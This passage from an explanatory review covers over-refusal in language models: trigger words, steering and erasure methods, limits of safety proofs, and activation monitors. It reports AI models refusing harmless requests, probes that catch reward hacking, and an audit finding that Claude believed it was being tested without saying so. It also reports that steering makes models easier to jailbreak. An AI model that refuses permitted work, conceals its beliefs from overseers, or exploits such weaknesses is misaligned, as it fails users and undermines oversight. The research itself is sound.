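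Adding a stray word is artificial, so the researchers also replaced words that were a normal part of harmless requests. For each prompt that most of the models refused, they used the model's ranking to find the content word most likely to cause refusal. Another model suggested synonyms with no association with harm, and the researchers chose the one that ranked lowest. As a control, they replaced the word that had the weakest effect.

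| Model | Original | Highest-ranked word replaced | Control word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93% | 65% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90% | 61% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 88% | 62% | 86% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48% | 28% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 8% | 12% |

Most of the drop in refusals came from finding the right word to replace. Replacing it with a random synonym from the suggestions lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points across the eight models, and choosing the lowest-ranked synonym instead lowered them by only another 2 to 8 points.

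The main weakness is that many of the replacements changed the request. The researchers had two other models judge whether each new prompt still made the same request. One accepted 33% of these replacements and the other 53%, compared with 81% and 95% or more for the control words. When the researchers counted only the replacements that both models accepted, refusals still fell by 5 to 20 points. This is a more reliable estimate of how much a single word matters in a harmless request. It is considerably smaller than the drops in the table, and most of the over-refusals remain.

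In several studies, changes that reduced over-refusal also made models somewhat more likely to answer harmful requests, so part of the models' safety behaviour seems to depend on wording.

### How harmless words become triggers

*Which Words a Model Fears* doesn't test whether safety training causes this sensitivity. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that it can. They trained chat models to refuse a set of harmful requests, then had GPT-4o rewrite those requests to be harmless. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about getting them legally.

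A Llama 3 model without safety training initially refused 4% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of looser paraphrases that shared less with the original requests. In a related Llama 2 model, activations on the cleaned-up requests were more similar to activations on harmless prompts the model refused than to activations on prompts it answered.

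The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with everything in the harmful requests, including phrases like "Can you help me". The training was unusually crude, though, and one version even refused 96% of school mathematics problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 harmless examples based on the cleaned-up requests, that figure fell to 1%.

Slurs and sexual terms could become triggers in the same way. If they appear mostly in requests that a model learns to refuse, the model may come to refuse prompts that contain them without representing how offensive they are. Slurs could therefore rank near the top even if the model has no concept of offensiveness. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could train a model to refuse requests containing a few mild insults, then test whether it also refuses requests containing stronger insults that were absent from the training.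 If the model had learned only which words go with refusal, the strength of an insult shouldn't matter.

Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, looked for tokens that trigger refusals in 25 models. For each model, they trained a small classifier to predict its refusals, found the tokens that most influenced the classifier, and had GPT-4o-mini write harmless prompts around them. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high in several model families, while Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", an ending found in many names for groups of people. But these tokens are triggers for the classifiers, and a classifier can predict a model's refusals well while relying on different words than the model does.

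### Wording against content

A word that triggers refusal in one prompt may not trigger it in another. For *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 340 safe prompts of 12 types and marked the word in each that seemed likely to cause refusal. All four models they tested answered every request for a definition or basic fact, including one about the chemical composition of sarin gas. But one of them, Qwen2-VL, fully refused 40% of requests to do something violent to an object, such as strangling a tangled string of Christmas lights. "Sarin" is surely more alarming than "strangle", so the kind of request must matter as well as the word.

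The researchers also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to an output, to find which words trigger refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Its results matched the marked words 82% of the time. This shows that people can often guess which word is responsible, though people and SHAP could both be wrong in the same way. When another model rephrased the prompts to avoid the triggers, the share of safe prompts that Llama answered rose from 91.6% to 98.7%. Telling Llama to ignore the trigger word raised the share only to 93.0%.

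Kwon (2026, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*) found in a pre-registered comparison that harmful content predicted refusal in a small Qwen model more strongly than alarming wording did (regression coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20). The coefficient for wording partly reflects differences between the datasets that supplied the harmless prompts.

This is consistent with the word experiments. Harmful content can be the main reason for refusal overall, while a single word determines whether a model refuses a harmless prompt that it was already close to refusing.

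### Refusing to rewrite or judge offensive text

Offensive words are unavoidable when the task is about offensive text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to make hateful or abusive messages inoffensive while keeping their meaning. The models refused or moralised in about 3 to 32% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

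The messages that models refused had higher toxicity scores than average in nearly all cases. About 20 to 60% of the refused messages contained swear words, depending on the dataset, but the effect of swearing can't be judged without knowing how common swear words are among all the messages. For example, if 50% of refused messages contained a swear word, that would suggest swearing matters a lot if only 25% of all messages contained one, but not at all if 50% did. Comparing datasets gives better evidence that swear words matter less than toxicity. Refused messages from HateXplain contained the fewest swear words, yet several models refused messages from that dataset most often. Im and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many names for social groups.

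For the groups that the messages target, they did make the necessary comparison:

ratio = share of refused messages about a group / share of all messages about that group

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political views, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of all messages concerned nationality, about 16% of the refused ones would. People might find a sexist message just as offensive as one about nationality, so this suggests the models respond partly to the topic. Refusals also depended on language, falling from 11.8% to 1.1% when the researchers translated the English messages into Chinese, had a model clean them up, and translated them back. The hateful content was much the same in both languages, so a language-independent representation of offensiveness can't be the main cause of these refusals.

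Explicit words sometimes seem to cause refusals. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), several models were asked to write replies countering hate speech. Only a model from Cohere refused, and only 0.9% of the time on one dataset. Most of its refusals were responses to crude insults for women. Giving the model the role of an NGO worker cut refusals to 0.05%, which again shows that a word's effect depends on the persona.

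*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on rating how offensive texts are, rating how polite other texts are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models had to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim or a disabled person. On average, they refused 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 1.4% of the logic prompts.

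The first average is misleading because two Llama 2 models refused 77% and 87% of the offensiveness prompts, while the median model refused only about 2%. Some refusals may also have been objections to speaking for a social group, since Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without one. The researchers also counted any reply that began with "No," as a refusal, so they may have miscounted a few genuine answers.

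Some models rarely or never refuse to rate offensive words. Llama-3.2-3B refused 0.1% of the offensiveness prompts, and Qwen2.5-32B refused none. Researchers comparing models' ratings with people's could choose models like these to avoid losing ratings of the most offensive words to refusals.

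## What such findings can guarantee about safety

Replacing a word or subtracting a direction often changes how many requests a model refuses. A developer may want a guarantee that holds for every input in a stated class, for example that swearing alone will never make a model refuse a harmless request. The experiments on refusal report only success rates on the prompts the researchers tried.

### What a perfect test result means

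Suppose a developer adds a swear word to each of 100 harmless requests, and the model answers all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^100. At a failure rate of 3%, this chance is about 5%:

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. Testing more prompts lowers this bound roughly in proportion, so 3,000 prompts without a failure would bring it to 0.1%. A service that received a million such requests a day could still wrongly refuse up to 1,000 of them.

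The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. If the developer tested mild English swear words, the bound doesn't cover slurs or prompts in Spanish. It also doesn't cover prompts chosen to make the model fail. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) rated the safety of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.97 on plain requests and 0.55 when a jailbreak prompt came first.

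### What a guarantee from an internal direction would need

Looking inside the model could in principle guarantee more than testing prompts can, because a mechanism might work the same way on prompts that nobody has tested. Suppose the developer finds a direction for offensiveness and ablates it to stop offensive words from causing refusals. The ablation would guarantee this result only if every statement in the left column of this table were true.

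| Requirement | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The direction captures offensiveness | No published study appears to have fitted one to people's ratings of words, and a shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the difference between paired texts |
| Every route from offensive words to refusal passes through it | Subtracting the shift that harmful words cause undid only 41 to 92% of the extra refusals |
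| Removing it leaves other behaviour alone | Steering one behaviour significantly changed 33 to 50% of the others tested |
| All of this holds on unfamiliar inputs | Persuasive wording lowered Latent Guard's accuracy in all 15 models |
| All of this holds after further training | A small change to GPT-2's weights undid its training against toxicity |

These results come from different models and concepts, so they don't prove that the developer's plan would fail. But a guarantee must hold in every case, so even if ablation prevented 92% of the extra refusals, the other 8% would be counterexamples.

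### Erasing what a linear probe can read

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) showed that no linear probe can learn a concept from a set of activations if and only if every group of texts, such as offensive and inoffensive ones, has the same average activation.

The proof relies on a property of the losses that researchers use to train probes. With these losses, a linear probe can't do better on a group than it would if every activation in the group were replaced by the group's average. If the two groups have the same average, this replacement gives the probe the same input for every text, so it can do no better than always giving the same answer.

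Ordinary ablation of a difference in means already makes the averages equal. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two groups, the formula is:

*x′* = *x* − [*w*·(*x* − *μ*) / (*w*·*r*)] *r*

Here *r* is the difference in means, *μ* is the average of all activations, and *w* is *r* adjusted for how the numbers in the activations vary together. In the toy sentiment model from the start, *r* is (4, 3), *μ* is (1, 0.5), and *w* is (1, 2). For "superb", *w*·(*x* − *μ*) is 8 and *w*·*r* is 10, so LEACE subtracts 0.8 times (4, 3).

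| Word | Original | After ordinary ablation | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| pleasant | (2, 1) | (0.24, −0.32) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| dull | (0, −1) | (0.48, −0.64) | (1.6, 0.2) |
| dreadful | (−2, −1) | (−0.24, 0.32) | (0.4, 0.8) |

After LEACE, the positive and negative words both average (1, 0.5). The squared changes add up to 30, compared with 35 for ordinary ablation.

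But the numbers still encode the words' sentiment. The first number is 0.8 or 1.2 for the positive words and 0.4 or 1.6 for the negative ones, so a rule that calls a word positive when this number is within 0.3 of 1 gets all four right. That rule is nonlinear, as are a model's MLPs, so later layers could use the same information.

Even a simple cutoff at 0.6 gets three of the four words right. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns the losses used in training rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still rank texts better than chance, as measured by AUROC, when the averages are equal.

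LEACE is nevertheless much more precise than earlier erasure methods. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from BERT by removing only 17 dimensions, while the older method of repeated probing removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. Erasing the same information at every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder method with the same guarantee raised the error to 3.24, so more than half of its damage came from removing information that LEACE left in place.

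A guarantee about a model's activations also doesn't extend to its behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier.

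One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over all the biographies but not within each profession, a distinction that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* emphasises. Similarly, erasing offensiveness from a mixture of jokes and questions could leave it readable among the jokes. For example, if offensive jokes had a reading of 1 and an equal number of offensive questions had a reading of −1, they would average to zero.

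Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no one can feasibly hide a concept from every non-linear probe without damaging other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a model trained under such erasure would learn to represent the concept non-linearly.

LEACE also works for continuous ratings if the probe is an ordinary linear regression. An experimenter could use it to erase the 17-country study's offensiveness scores from every layer of the model, then check whether offensive words still caused refusals. If they did, the model could refuse without a linear representation of those scores.

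### A direction can control behaviour without being the route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping activations along a direction can change a model's output exactly as expected even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Its simplest example is a network that turns an input *x* into the activation (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second number plus the third. Because the second number is always 0, the output equals *x* and comes entirely from the third number.

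Suppose the input is 2, so the activation is (2, 0, 2). An experimenter takes the direction halfway between the first two axes and sets the activation's value along it to what it would be for an input of 6. This adds (2, 2, 0), so the activation becomes (4, 2, 2) and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second can affect the output but is normally always 0. The swap changes the second number based on variation in the first, which makes the direction misleadingly seem to carry the input perfectly.

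Ablating the same direction works only while the first number follows the input. In that case, ablation also gives the desired result, turning (2, 0, 2) into (1, −1, 2) and making the output 0. If an unfamiliar input produced (0, 0, 2), the reading along the direction would already be 0, so ablation would change nothing and the output would still be 2. An experimenter who tested only normal inputs would see ablation succeed and miss this failure.

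Makelov and colleagues note that the example is somewhat artificial, because rotating the axes would make the misleading direction look like the real one. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, so the distinction between the two directions is more meaningful.

A real case occurred in GPT-2 small when the model had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences about one person giving something to another. Swapping one direction in an MLP reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 47%. Swapping the MLP's entire activation widened the gap by 8%, which suggests that the MLP doesn't normally carry this information. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output lowered the 47% reduction to 13.5%.

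A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Swapping it reduced the gap by 141%, so the model on average came to prefer the wrong name, and the reduction was still 128% after the corresponding removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject the method, and they argue that residual-stream directions are less prone to this illusion. That is reassuring for the refusal direction, but someone looking for offensiveness in a model's MLPs would need to run both checks.

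### Steering can weaken defences that a normal test misses

Steering along a direction can have side effects that standard tests don't reveal, even when the model uses that direction. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it preserves closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce over-refusal. Robust specificity means it also preserves that related behaviour on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

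The researchers used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that steering would preserve those refusals. The researchers then put 25 jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. The table shows the results before and after steering with a difference in means.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
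|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering reduced over-refusal in every model and changed safety on plain requests little except in the smaller Llama, but safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.15 to 0.28. A developer who tested only over-refusal and plain requests might release the steered model without noticing that drop.

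One of the five methods first makes the over-refusal direction perpendicular to the direction for justified refusals. In theory this should protect those refusals, but the method still lowered safety under jailbreaks by 0.09 to 0.25. This isn't very surprising, because perpendicular directions can influence each other in later layers.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model, so steering that makes the model answer harmless requests more readily does the same for disguised harmful ones. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer of the Qwen model, where jailbroken requests lie near harmless ones, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it. They also doubt that including known jailbreaks when choosing the steering would protect against new ones.

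A developer who steered a model to ignore swearing could have the same problem. The model might answer the bread question and still refuse a plainly worded request for help with fraud, but it could also become easier to trick with a disguised request.

### Proofs about very small models

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a model's mechanism to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 tiny models, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63.

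There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could test them all. Doing so proved that the average accuracy was 99.92%. This method would be hopeless for a real language model, because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length.

Knowing how the models find the largest number can shorten the proof. The attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, so 9 gets about 12 times as much attention as 7. The head then copies whatever it attends to most. A proof can use this to cover many inputs at once instead of checking each one.

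The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing a proof. These are three of them, with averages over the 151 models:

| Method | Proven accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the main parts of the model separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the full explanation of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input. It can't rule out mistakes on the remaining 4.7% of inputs, although the models make them on only 0.08%. The gap arises because a proof has to use the most harmful possible value for any part the explanation leaves out, whereas an ordinary ablation might use that part's average value.

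These worst-case assumptions can make a bound useless. When the researchers approximated several of a model's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. If each layer of a 30-layer model could at worst double an unexplained error, a proof would have to allow for the error growing about a billion times.

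Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. This might give useful bounds for larger models, but the bounds would no longer be guaranteed. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler explanation should give a shorter proof. Proofs could be useful for this even if they never cover a whole chatbot.

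A proof also needs an exact definition of success, and "offensive" doesn't have one, unlike "the largest of four numbers". A developer could prove that no reply will contain a word from a fixed list, for instance by adding a program that withholds any reply that does. The program requires no understanding of the model, and it wouldn't stop a reply like "They must have wanted an idiot" unless "idiot" was on the list.

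### Internal signals as one monitor among several

Monitoring a model is easier than guaranteeing that it is safe. A monitor is useful if it catches some failures that other checks miss, even if it doesn't catch them all. It also reads the activations without changing them, so it can't have the side effects of steering.

Suppose a text classifier catches 80% of abusive replies and a probe on the activations catches 60%. Together they miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4) if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% if the probe catches only replies that the classifier also catches. A developer therefore needs to know which abusive replies the probe catches that the classifier misses, as well as how accurate the probe is overall. A system that acts when either one flags a reply can also have a false-alarm rate as high as the sum of their separate rates.

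Probes for offensiveness and harm could be used to detect wrongful refusals. If a model refused a message that scored high for offensiveness and low for harm, the system could have a second model check whether the request was harmful. A mistake by the probes would usually lead only to an unnecessary check. The developer would still have to test the probes regularly on new kinds of messages and after each round of training.

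Companies already use internal signals to look for other problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on a task to get a better score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of a model, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

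Such tools may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

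Lindsey sees a growing need to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. But the UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Monitors are also better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but says that failure to do so "tells us little". Similarly, a high reading from a well-tested offensiveness probe would be a good reason to check a reply, but a low one could just mean that the reply contains a kind of insult missing from the probe's training data.
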